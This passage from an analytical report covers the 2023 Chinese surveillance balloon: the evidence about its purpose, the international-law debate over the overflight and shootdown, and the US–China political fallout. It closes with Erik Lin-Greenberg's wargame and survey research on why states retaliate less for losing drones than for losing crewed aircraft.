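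On 3 February, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the craft was a civilian airship for research, mainly into the weather, with "limited self-steering capability", and that westerly winds had carried it far off course (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry*, 2023). The ministry expressed regret and attributed the entry to force majeure, a legal term for events outside a state's control.

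The American evidence against the civilian part of this account came mainly from photographs and intelligence about the manufacturer. Handley quoted an unnamed State Department official who said that U-2 images showed an array of antennas probably capable of intercepting communications and locating their source. The official added that the solar panels could power several intelligence sensors and that the equipment didn't match that of a weather balloon. The official also said that the manufacturer had a direct relationship with the Chinese military and that similar balloons had flown over more than 40 countries on five continents. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) linked the wider programme to the People's Liberation Army. On 3 February the Pentagon had also identified a second balloon, over Latin America, as a Chinese surveillance balloon.

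China didn't publish instrument lists, research plans or data that might have supported its description of the balloon. The American government also kept much of its evidence secret, but it released more than China did, and the equipment it described would be odd on a weather balloon. This evidence makes a surveillance purpose likely, but it is much less useful for judging whether China intended to send the balloon over Montana. Wind can blow a military balloon off course as easily as a scientific one, so China's explanation that the wind carried it there could be true even if its account of the balloon's purpose was wrong.

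The United States used a similar cover story during the Cold War, when it sent balloons with cameras over the Soviet Union and told Moscow they were weather balloons. Declassified documents later confirmed that they were gathering intelligence (Jackson, Johnson and Montazzoli, *The Chinese balloon shoot-down incident and the law*, 2023).

### How the assessment changed

American officials initially treated the route as deliberate. VanHerck said on 6 February that he thought the path was "purposely built". Three days later Jedidiah Royal, a senior Pentagon official for Asia, told the Senate hearing that it would be wrong to describe the operation as purely a mistake. Some officials thought the route over nuclear missile fields and the timing, just before Blinken was due to visit Beijing, were too convenient to be accidental.

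Within a week this view was weakening. An official told NPR that the government now suspected the balloon had been meant to watch Guam and Hawaii. NPR's *Militaries have sought to use spy balloons for centuries* (2023) reported a growing belief in Washington that the balloon had ended up thousands of miles from its intended course. Guam and Hawaii both have major American bases, so this theory supported China's claim that wind had blown the balloon off course, but not its claim that the balloon was civilian.

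In April, NBC News cited senior American officials as saying that the balloon had picked up signals from several military sites, passed over some of them more than once, and transmitted data to Beijing in real time (summarised in The Washington Times, 2023). Sabrina Singh, a Pentagon spokeswoman, replied that real-time transmission was "not confirmed" and that the government was still assessing what China had gathered. But she also said that the balloon could manoeuvre and had been "purposefully driven" along its track.

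By June the Pentagon had reached a firmer conclusion. Its press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said that the balloon could collect intelligence but had not done so while crossing the United States, according to DW's *Chinese spy balloon did not collect information, US says*. McCarthy and Britzky's *Chinese surveillance balloon did not collect information over US, Pentagon says* reports that Ryder also credited American countermeasures, saying, "Certainly the efforts that we made contributed."

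Milley went further in an interview that September, saying that the intelligence agencies had high confidence that the balloon had collected nothing. One leading theory was that high-altitude winds had blown it off course on its way to Hawaii, and Milley said its motor could not push against them. CBS News' *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* (2023) added that experts who examined the wreckage found its sensors had never been switched on over the continental United States. Milley called the craft "a spy balloon", as Radio Free Asia's *Did a US official deny the Chinese balloon's spying activities?* pointed out, but some Chinese social media users took the interview as an admission that the spying story was false.

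NBC's April account and the Pentagon's June statement cannot both be right about whether the balloon collected intelligence. The Pentagon's assessment deserves more weight because it followed months of work on the wreckage, while NBC's sources spoke before that work was finished. But the Pentagon had an interest in the answer, since it had promised that waiting to shoot the balloon down would be safe, and the public can't check the forensic findings. NBC's sources may have seen signs of transmission and mistaken their purpose. In December 2023, NBC reported that the balloon had used an American internet provider to communicate, primarily for navigation.

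The claim that American countermeasures helped is also hard to reconcile with the finding about the sensors. If nobody ever switched the sensors on, covering equipment on the ground made no difference to what they recorded. The countermeasures could have mattered if they led the Chinese operators to leave the sensors off, but neither Ryder nor Milley publicly explained how that might have happened.

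Officials also gave conflicting accounts of the route. VanHerck and Singh described the course as China's choice, while Milley attributed it to the wind. The balloon might have been blown off its intended route over the Pacific, and its operators might then have used their limited steering to pass over useful sites. That would fit parts of both accounts, but it is hard to see why the operators would have steered toward those sites if the sensors stayed off.

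The next substantial disclosure came in February 2025, when Newsweek reported on a military study of the wreckage. The National Air and Space Intelligence Center in Ohio had written the 75-page study, according to La Voce di New York's *Il pallone spia cinese intercettato negli USA era dotato di tecnologie americane* (2025). The balloon carried parts from at least five American companies, including an Iridium satellite communication module, and some of its equipment sat in a foam cooler. Its technology matched a 2022 Chinese patent held by researchers at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with military ties. The balloon also had empty storage compartments that might have held small gliders to launch in midair and gather more detailed data.

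Straight Arrow News' *2023 Chinese spy balloon contained US tech* described concern that the parts pointed to a possible failure of export controls. An official had already confirmed to ABC News in June 2023 that the balloon contained American equipment. The parts do not settle whether the balloon was spying, because a research balloon could use the same commercial components. The patent is stronger evidence of a link to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department blacklisted the Aerospace Information Research Institute, apparently the same institute, for supporting the balloon programme, The Washington Times (2025) reported. None of this contradicts the finding that the balloon collected nothing over the United States, because the study concerned what the balloon could do.

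### Who knew in Beijing

On 9 February 2023 American officials told members of Congress that Xi Jinping, China's leader, may not have known about the mission. A source familiar with the briefing told CNN (2023) that the administration believed senior military and Communist Party leaders were also unaware that the balloon was over the United States, and that Beijing was still trying to find out what had happened. China's foreign ministry took more than 12 hours after the Pentagon's announcement to offer its first explanation, which is consistent with this account.

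Analysts gave plausible reasons why the news might not have reached China's top leaders. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that balloon launches had become routine because other countries rarely objected, so nobody senior was examining their political risks. Drew Thompson, of the National University of Singapore, thought that Xi's concentration of power could have made the problem worse, because the junior officials able to watch such missions closely may have lacked the authority or political judgement to stop them.

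Alfred Wu, Thompson's colleague in Singapore, doubted that Xi would allow subordinates so much freedom. He thought Xi might have accepted an incident that distracted the public from a weak economy, and might have misjudged how strongly Americans would react. Wu also suspected that Washington was saying Xi didn't know so that he could save face and talks could continue. That is a good reason to be cautious about the briefing, because the claim was useful to the administration whether or not it was true.

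Xi could have approved the surveillance programme without knowing about this flight, or known about a flight to Hawaii without knowing that the balloon had drifted to Montana. If the Hawaii theory is right, the people who launched the balloon may not have expected it to reach Montana. The overflight would then be close to accidental escalation in RAND's sense, since nobody in authority ordered it. If an officer sent the balloon over the United States on purpose and misjudged the reaction, the overflight was inadvertent escalation.

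The uncertainty is similar to the one over the glider, where nobody outside China knows whether the captain acted on orders. With the balloon, however, the operators might have been unable to bring it back even if Beijing had learned of the problem on the first day. Beijing could still have warned Washington, but no public evidence shows that it did so before the Americans raised the matter.

### Force majeure and a state's airspace

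The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, recognizes each state's sovereignty over its airspace. The Conversation's *Did China's balloon violate international law?* explained that the law does not settle how high that airspace extends. But Jackson and colleagues, three military lawyers writing in a personal capacity, found that both the United States and China regard 60,000 feet as well within sovereign airspace. An unmanned balloon also counts as an aircraft under the convention's rules. China called the balloon an airship, but that makes no legal difference, according to McGill University's *The Curious Case of the Wayward Balloons*.

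The more important question is whether the balloon was a civil aircraft or a state aircraft, a category that includes military craft, because the two classifications would have had different consequences. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, in the Lieber Institute's *Balloons are Not Always Joyful* (2023), treated it as a state aircraft. EJIL: Talk!'s *Skies, Spies, and Scientific Surveys* reached a different conclusion about the use of force.

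| Legal question | If it was a civil aircraft | If it was a state aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Did it need permission to enter? | Yes, for Jackson and colleagues; probably not if its work was purely scientific, for EJIL: Talk! | Yes, at least if it was there for surveillance |
| Was it immune from seizure? | No | In principle, though Heintschel von Heinegg argues that spying without permission forfeits immunity |
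| Could the United States shoot it down? | A specific rule prohibits weapons against civil aircraft in flight | That rule does not apply, but general limits on force between states may |

By pleading force majeure, China accepted that the balloon had entered American airspace but sought to excuse the entry. Under draft rules by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the plea requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible for the state to comply with its obligations. A state can't rely on the plea if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it accepted the risk. Heintschel von Heinegg argued that China had accepted the risk because anyone who flies a high-altitude balloon can foresee a change in the wind.

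This seems a strong answer even if China never intended the balloon to reach Montana. Jackson and colleagues added that Beijing announced the supposed emergency only after Washington disclosed the flight. Heintschel von Heinegg also thought that by pleading force majeure, China implicitly admitted that the entry would otherwise be unlawful. Beijing neither admitted nor denied a violation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Sovereign airspace and beyond downed balloon raises legal questions*.

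The legality of the shootdown is more contested. China protested in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023) that the Americans had attacked a civilian craft after the Pentagon had said it posed no threat to people on the ground. Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng said the balloon had been about to leave American airspace anyway. The rule against using weapons on civil aircraft comes from a 1984 amendment to the Chicago Convention. The United States never joined the amendment, but Leiden Law Blog's *Shooting down Chinese high altitude balloon unlawful use of force* argued that the rule still binds it as customary law.

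EJIL: Talk! found no lawful basis for destroying the balloon, even if it was a military craft. It argued that a state may use force against an intruding state aircraft only in self-defence against an armed attack, and that gathering information is not one. Jackson and colleagues agreed that the spying probably fell short of a use of force, but they justified the shootdown as a reprisal, a normally unlawful act in response to another state's breach. Heintschel von Heinegg rejected that argument because reprisals belong to the law of war. He argued that the United States was enforcing its own law in its own territory and needed no special excuse.

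Julian Ku, the law professor who had argued that China's seizure of the glider was illegal, also defended the shootdown. In Radio Free Asia's *Did the U.S. balloon strike violate international norms?*, he said that international law places few restrictions on force against unmanned aircraft that violate a country's airspace. The absence of a crew weakens China's case. States adopted the 1984 amendment after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean passenger jet, and the need to protect people aboard gives little reason not to shoot down an unmanned balloon. But the absence of a crew doesn't by itself create a right to destroy another state's property, so the American case still depends on sovereignty over the airspace.

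That case fits somewhat awkwardly with the American position on the glider. Ku had argued in 2016 that sovereign immunity would protect the glider even in China's territorial waters, whereas under Heintschel von Heinegg's argument a spying balloon would lose immunity because it had entered without permission. The United States did not have to reconcile the two positions in 2023, because China insisted that the balloon was civilian and so gave up any claim to the immunity that Washington had demanded for its glider.

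## The political aftermath of the balloon in Washington and Beijing

Chinese balloons had crossed the United States before without causing a dispute because the public did not know about them, but in February 2023 people in Montana could see one. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he had never known an adversary to fly a reconnaissance aircraft "you could see from the ground with your own eyes", according to the committee's *House Unanimously Passes McCaul Resolution Condemning Chinese Spy Balloon* (2023).

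The balloon's slowness also helped make it a national event. A spy plane might have left within hours, but the balloon stayed overhead for two days after the Pentagon announced it. Biden had already authorised the military to destroy it, but the public saw a Chinese craft drifting from state to state. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What China's Surveillance Balloon Says About U.S.-China Relations* (2023), thought the stakes were fairly low, since China's satellites could probably gather similar information. Even so, the balloon dominated the news, and demands in Congress for an immediate shootdown left Biden, in Sacks's view, with "little decision space".

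American officials had expected trouble if the news got out. Two officials in the second Trump administration later told Fox News about State Department records of private talks on 1 February, the day before the announcement. By their account, Blinken warned a senior Chinese diplomat that publicity could have "profound implications for our relationship". Another American official told Chinese counterparts that the longer the problem lasted, the more likely the public was to hear of it. These accounts come from Biden's political opponents, and Blinken's spokesperson replied that he had argued strongly for telling the public. Still, the accounts suggest that the State Department feared publicity at least as much as the flight itself.

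### The postponed visit to Beijing

Blinken was due to leave for Beijing on the evening of Friday 3 February. Politico's *Blinken's China trip postponed over Chinese balloon* (2023) listed his meetings for 5 and 6 February. The trip was to follow up a November 2022 meeting in Bali, where Biden and Xi had agreed to resume high-level talks. DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023) reported that he postponed it hours before departure because, he said, the balloon had created conditions that would undermine the trip's purpose. A senior State Department official acknowledged China's statement of regret but called the balloon's presence unacceptable. The official said the department had consulted Congress before deciding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy* (2023).

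Beijing played down the postponement. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023) that neither government had ever announced a visit and that China respected the American decision.

Sacks thought the postponement lost Blinken a chance to discuss how to avoid or manage such incidents, but he also thought that going ahead was "politically untenable". Charlie Parton, a retired British diplomat, disagreed. He said in Radio Free Asia's *Balloon episode shows US-China crisis management weakness* (2023) that Blinken should have gone and raised the balloon at every level, to "put all the blame on the Chinese". Parton's plan would have kept the two governments talking, but Blinken would have been in or near Beijing when the F-22 fired, early on Sunday morning local time. The United States would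 have had to destroy the balloon during the visit or let it drift out to sea.

### Anger in Congress

Pressure on Biden continued after the shootdown. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat, announced a hearing on the day of the shootdown and said he was "demanding answers from the Biden Administration". On 7 February, some Republicans heckled Biden during his State of the Union address, in which he challenged his audience to name a world leader who would change places with Xi.

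Two days later the House voted 419–0, with fifteen members not voting, to condemn China for a "brazen violation" of American sovereignty. *U.S. House votes to condemn China over balloon surveillance program* (Mascaro, 2023) described the vote as a rare and swift bipartisan rebuke, in which the Republican-led House set aside its criticism of Biden for the moment. McCaul still criticized Biden, telling the House that the president should have shot the balloon down before it entered American airspace and that China had sent it to test the administration.

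On the day of the House vote, officials gave classified briefings to both chambers and Tester held his hearing. He told the Pentagon's witnesses that he didn't "want a damn balloon going over the United States" when the military could have destroyed it near Alaska. The classified briefing seemed to reassure some members, according to *DoD Struggles to Answer Questions on Chinese Balloon in Congressional Testimony* (2023). The Senate later passed two resolutions of its own without opposition. One, from the Republican Josh Hawley, condemned China and called for more openness from the administration, according to his office's *Hawley Resolution to Condemn China and Demand Transparency over Spy Balloon Incident* (2023).

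None of these resolutions had the force of law, but they showed that Biden could expect little support from either party if he appeared lenient towards the next intrusion.

### Three more shootdowns

Radar detected another object on the day of the House vote. American fighters shot it down off northern Alaska on Friday 10 February, then shot down a second object over Canada's Yukon territory on Saturday and a third over Lake Huron on Sunday. VanHerck told reporters that he believed NORAD and US Northern Command had never fired on anything in American airspace before that month, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023).

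NORAD had changed how it filtered its radar data, and the sky had probably not become any busier. A radar picks up birds, weather and other clutter as well as aircraft, so its operators set "velocity gates" that discard anything moving too slowly to be of interest. A balloon drifts at about the speed of the wind, so these gates can discard it too. VanHerck explained that a radar set to show everything from a speed of zero up to, say, 100 would display far more information. By his account, as much as 98 per cent of the military's raw radar data was not routinely analysed in 2021.

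After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted its radar filters to show smaller and slower objects. It could have done so earlier, because the administration had briefed Congress on China's balloons in August 2022, but VanHerck said he had not seen a need.

Lowering such a threshold lets operators see intruders they would otherwise miss, but also more things that don't matter. A Canadian general at NORAD told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the lower setting risked more false contacts, possibly including birds and windblown dust. He thought the change had probably revealed the three objects. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the military was finding more objects partly because it was "looking for more".

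All three objects were real, so the radars had not malfunctioned. The false alarm came when officials had to decide whether the objects were dangerous, because the new radar settings helped them find slow craft but did little to identify them. NORAD detected the Lake Huron object over Canada at about 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday, for example, and sent F-15s, which reached the area shortly before dark and could not find it. The radar operators then lost it too. Several hours later they picked up an intermittent contact further east, which VanHerck thought was probably the same object. Pilots who did get close to the objects flew past at several hundred miles an hour and could not describe them reliably.

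Officials found no sign that the three objects had crews, engines or radio transmissions. They gave two reasons for destroying them anyway.

The first reason was air safety. Two of the objects were at about 40,000 feet and the third at about 20,000, while airliners crossing the continent fly at roughly 30,000. The Chinese balloon had flown far above that traffic, so this was a good reason for treating the objects differently. The second reason was that officials could not rule out surveillance. This was weaker, because it would apply to almost any object they had failed to identify. When a reporter asked whether anyone had contacted the companies that make weather balloons, Kirby said he did not know of anyone who had.

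On 16 February Biden said that the objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions, and that nothing so far connected them to China's balloon programme or to surveillance by any other country (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023). The United States and Canada soon abandoned their searches for wreckage. A press report suggested that one object might have been an amateur group's balloon worth about $12. Documents released in 2024 traced debris from the Lake Huron object to a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment.

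The fighters used AIM-9X missiles, which cost roughly $400,000 each at the time, so the missiles for the three shootdowns cost more than $1 million. VanHerck said pilots had considered using their guns, which would have been far cheaper. They rejected the idea because the objects were so hard to see that a pilot close enough to shoot might have flown into the target or its debris.

Political pressure may also have made the government quicker to fire on the later objects. The New York Times' *Biden Says 3 Recent Flying Objects Were Likely Not Surveillance Craft* described Biden as "whipsawed" between critics who thought he had been too slow with the balloon and others who thought he had overreacted to the later objects. On 16 February, a reporter asked him about the charge that he had acted under political pressure, and he did not answer. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove the charge,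 since the new radar settings and the risk to airliners could have led to the same decisions. Biden ordered his staff to draw up "sharper rules" for separating dangerous objects from harmless ones, and a better inventory of unmanned craft in American airspace. He said the rules would be secret so that adversaries could not use them to evade American defences.

### Beijing's change of tone

China's first statement, on 3 February, expressed regret. By the next day the foreign ministry was accusing American politicians and media of using the balloon to "attack and smear China". On 5 February it protested against the shootdown, calling it "a clear overreaction", and reserved the right to respond further. A defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, reserved the right to take "necessary measures to deal with similar situations", Xinhua reported. This left open the possibility that China would shoot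 down an American craft in the future, without committing it to act.

On 13 February China's foreign ministry began making its own accusations. Its spokesman Wang Wenbin said American high-altitude balloons had entered Chinese airspace without permission more than ten times since the start of 2022. He also said American ships and aircraft had carried out 657 close reconnaissance sorties in the South China Sea that year (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 13, 2023*, 2023). A White House spokeswoman called the balloon claim false.

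Reporters pressed Wang for evidence the next day. He said the balloons had taken off from the United States since May 2022 and circled the globe, but he would not say how high they had flown, which parts of China they had crossed or how Beijing knew whose they were. Washington had categorically denied the accusation, but Wang claimed that it had not, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 14, 2023* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

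Kirby most firmly denied that the United States flew *surveillance* balloons over China, while Wang spoke only of high-altitude balloons. Both men could have been telling the truth if American research or commercial balloons had drifted across China. But China made the accusation only after losing its own balloon and gave no details that anyone could check, so its claim is poor evidence of an American spying programme.

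State media followed the official line. The Global Times ran Wang's accusation as an unqualified headline, *US high-altitude balloons have illegally flown over Chinese airspace* (2023). China Daily (2023) presented Washington's handling of the incident as a test of whether it sincerely wanted better relations. Wang ridiculed the American shootdowns, quoting a comparison of them to "shooting mosquitoes with flak guns".

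Public opinion in China is harder to judge. Some social media users seized on General Milley's September interview, but posts on censored platforms are weak evidence of what most people thought. Beijing had reason not to encourage public anger, since demanding revenge would have been awkward while it was describing the flight as an accident.

### What the two governments did and did not do

The practical consequences were much milder than the language.

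| Area | Action taken | Action avoided or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Military | The United States destroyed the balloon; China refused a call between defence ministers | China did not retaliate with force |
| Diplomatic | The United States postponed Blinken's visit; China lodged formal protests | Neither government broke off relations |
| Economic | The United States restricted exports to six Chinese entities | The United States held back planned measures on Huawei and Xinjiang |

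On 10 February, the Commerce Department added five companies and a research institute to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending them goods covered by American export rules without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds Six to Entity List for Supporting PRC Military Modernization* (2023) says that the six supported the Chinese military's work on balloons and airships, and that the department would probably deny any licence applications. China threatened countermeasures against American entities, VOV World reported.

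Some American officials had expected the balloon to speed up other measures against China, but the State Department delayed those measures. On 6 February Rick Waters, who ran its China office, emailed his staff to postpone "non-balloon actions" so the department could focus on a "symmetric and calibrated response". *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* (Martina, 2023) reported that the delayed measures included tighter export rules for the telecoms company Huawei and sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In late March Waters told staff that the department would "move on" from the balloon.

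Martina's sources were officials who disliked this policy, and the balloon was not the only cause of the delays. The department had already put off the Xinjiang sanctions in October 2022 and again in January 2023, the second time because Blinken was about to visit. Still, the email shows that officials tried to keep the dispute from spreading. Craig Singleton, a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thought the department had fallen into "a trap of its own making" by giving up leverage to resume talks. A Chinese official confirmed to Reuters that a new visit would be more likely if Washington shelved the issue, and that Beijing did not want the FBI to publish details of its investigation. In July McCaul subpoenaed the State Department's classified list of planned measures to find out what it had delayed.

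### The repair of relations

High-level contact resumed two weeks after the shootdown, when Blinken met Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign policy official, for an hour at a security conference in Munich. The meeting did not go smoothly, and Blinken said China's surveillance programme had been "exposed to the world", according to FOX 29's *Blinken meets with China's top diplomat for first time*.

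In May, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang for more than eight hours in Vienna. Neither government announced the meeting beforehand, so it avoided the publicity that had ruined the February visit. An American official said afterwards that both sides regarded the balloon incident as "unfortunate" (PBS, *Top Biden aide tells China that U.S. wants to move beyond*). On 21 May Biden blamed the "silly balloon" for the breakdown in talks and predicted a thaw "very shortly" (UPI, 2023).

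Blinken finally reached Beijing on 18 June. Fortune (2023) reported that he talked with Foreign Minister Qin Gang for nearly six hours and that the two agreed to continue high-level discussions, although China said relations were at their lowest point since the two countries established ties. Before leaving, Blinken said of the balloon, "That chapter should be closed", according to NBC News' *Spy balloon 'chapter should be closed' after China talks*.

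Biden reopened the dispute almost at once. He told donors that Xi had not known about the balloon and had been "very embarrassed" when the United States shot it down, according to KTVZ's *Fierce backlash in Beijing to Biden likening Xi to a dictator*. He also likened Xi to a dictator. Fortune (2023) reported that a Chinese spokeswoman called this "a blatant political provocation", but that the State Department said it would keep communication open. Talks continued, with Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo both visiting China that summer. On 15 November, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to restore military talks, among other things.

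Blinken's visit took place almost four and a half months (133 days) after its original date, which is probably the fairest measure of the diplomacy lost. The loss is about three months if the Vienna meeting counts as the real resumption. Blaming the balloon for the more than nine months between the shootdown and the Biden–Xi meeting would exaggerate its effect, because the leaders had no meeting scheduled for early 2023. Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution told Radio Free Asia that many had expected early 2023 to be a window for building "guardrails" against confrontation. But it is doubtful that Blinken would have achieved much in February, since the main result of his June visit was an agreement to keep talking.

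## The view that losing a machine is easier to contain than losing a crew

Nobody was aboard the glider or the balloon, and neither government responded to its loss with force. One explanation is that a government has less reason to retaliate when it has lost only a machine. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and argues that a state will retaliate less for a lost drone than for a crewed aircraft lost in the same circumstances, which makes the dispute less likely to escalate.

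*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) illustrates this view with two Russian losses. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

### Why a lost drone may provoke less

Part of the argument is that a dead or captured pilot produces much more anger than a wrecked machine. Anger makes people want to punish whoever wronged them and more willing to take risks to do so.

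The other part of the argument is practical. Governments also retaliate to protect their reputation and to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons that made the first one possible or by showing that they will punish attackers. If they match their response to the harm they suffered, a small loss calls for only a small response, and a stronger one could provoke a stronger reply. A lost drone also leaves no prisoner or body, so its owner can more easily deny the loss or say nothing.

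A state that holds back because it isn't angry might still retaliate if the loss of a machine humiliated it. If it holds back because the loss is minor, repeated losses could end its restraint, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that this might happen sooner for a state with few drones.

The theory is about how the owner of a lost craft responds, so it applies to Washington after the glider seizure and to Beijing after the balloon shootdown. It doesn't cover American anger at the balloon, because the United States was the country it flew over.

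### The 2017 wargames

To test the theory, Lin-Greenberg gave seven teams the same crisis and changed only the aircraft (*Game of Drones*, 2019). He held the games at Harvard University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to the teams, and half of them had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. Nobody played the enemy, so the teams responded to a fixed script.

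In the script, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, is in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. He told the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

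All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. One drone team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighters to escort future drones. A third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight. The absence of a crew did not rule out a strike from the start, since the fourth team first agreed to destroy the missile site. It then backed down for fear of escalation and chose a show of force, according to Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019).

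The teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit the damage. One targeted aircraft hangars because few people were likely to be inside. Another planned to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace. The third planned to attack only forces that obstructed its recovery of the bodies. Two of these teams were willing to send troops into Katunia to recover the remains. No team that had lost a drone took comparable risks for the wreckage, although one was prepared to recover or destroy it if that was easy.

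The mood also differed. Some members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew in the game said, "The gloves are off." But both groups mostly discussed deterrence, reputation and the risk of a wider war. The drone teams were more concerned than Lin-Greenberg had expected that inaction would invite another attack. The games therefore support the practical part of his theory better than the emotional part. He suggests that military training in the laws of war may have discouraged participants from talking openly about revenge.

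Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for the usual statistical tests, but all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost an uncrewed one did. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have produced this split only once in 35 times.

A more important limit is that the design compared a lost drone with four deaths, so it could not show how the teams would have reacted if the crew had survived. The MC-12 also cost about four times as much as the Predator, but this probably mattered little, since the teams that lost it never mentioned money.

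### What the surveys measured

Lin-Greenberg followed the games with a survey of 158 American military officers, who read about a similar shootdown. They could choose no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

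The dissertation gives detailed results for two surveys, one of 78 officers and one of 1,609 members of the American public, which offered the same five options. In the scenario, a rival shot down either a U-2 with one pilot or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace. The table shows how many people chose a show of force or an airstrike when the rival was a strong regional power.

| What happened | Officers choosing a military response | Public choosing a military response |
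|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 17 of 21 (81%) | 48% |
| Pilot captured | 13 of 19 (68%) | 48% |
| Pilot rescued | 10 of 19 (53%) | 34% |
| Drone lost | 7 of 19 (37%) | 16% |

On a scale from 1 (no action) to 5 (an airstrike), officers' responses averaged 4.2 when the pilot died and 3.1 when the aircraft was a drone. The public's responses averaged 3.5 and 2.5. Both groups' responses were about one step milder when the aircraft was a drone, such as sanctions instead of a show of force.

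The comparison with a rescued pilot is the most informative because nobody died in either case. Among officers, the difference was just three people, but among the public, support for a military response was still more than twice as high for the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people see an attack on a crewed aircraft as proof that the attacker is willing to kill, whatever happens to the pilot.

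The surveys also show that restraint is only a tendency. Four of the 19 officers who had lost a drone wanted an airstrike. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response".

In a separate experiment, the officers considered how to respond to an armed foreign aircraft approaching a coalition base. If it was a drone, 51 per cent would have shot it down, compared with 10 per cent if it had a pilot. Several explained that shooting down a drone would send a message without killing anyone. The officers were therefore more willing to attack a rival's drone, as well as less inclined to retaliate for the loss of their own.

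Respondents to a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) survey were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and less willing to retaliate for losing a drone. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports the survey, which asked 259 Americans recruited online about an unnamed territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. Shooting down a foreign aircraft over the disputed territory was approved by 72 per cent if it was a drone and 45 per cent if it had a crew. If the rival had already shot down one of their own country's aircraft, 64 per cent approved of shooting down the rival's next aircraft when the one lost had a crew, compared with 23 per cent when it was a drone.

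The last question may exaggerate the difference. The proposed retaliation was to shoot down the rival's next military aircraft "whether unmanned or manned". Respondents who had lost a drone were therefore asked to approve an act that might kill a pilot, with no option of destroying only a drone in return.

CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of whom had served in a military. Their answers on retaliation were close to those of the American public. Across the survey, though, people with military service were more likely than others to support retaliation for a lost drone, and no more likely to support it for a lost crew. CNAS suggests they may see the attack itself as hostile even if nobody dies. This is a reason for caution about the theory, because people with military service advise leaders in a crisis.

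### More conflicts, but milder ones

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) extends the argument to drones in disputes short of war generally. Lin-Greenberg expects drones to produce "more but milder conflicts", a phrase Lucas Schleusener quotes in a review. He predicts that leaders will use drones where they would not have risked a pilot and that rivals will shoot some down, but that the owners usually won't retaliate. In his terms, drones add rungs to the escalation ladder below the point where people start to die.

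In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. A summit between President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then collapsed. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News, for *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. He said Washington would have ignored the loss, and Moscow would have been too embarrassed to admit that a foreign aircraft had crossed its territory.

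The claim about Washington is plausible, because the pilot's survival exposed the American cover story that the U-2 was a weather plane. The claim about Moscow is more doubtful. Khrushchev was evidently ready to publicise the shootdown, since he announced it two days before revealing that he had the pilot.

Lin-Greenberg calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic." He does not claim that drones prevent war, and he leaves open what will happen as they become more autonomous. Amer Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, objects that the book studies one incident at a time but gives advice about whole conflicts. The book does not establish whether a larger number of milder clashes would mean less violence overall. This is a fair criticism of its policy advice, but it does not undermine the narrower finding about how governments react to a single loss.

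### American drones lost over China

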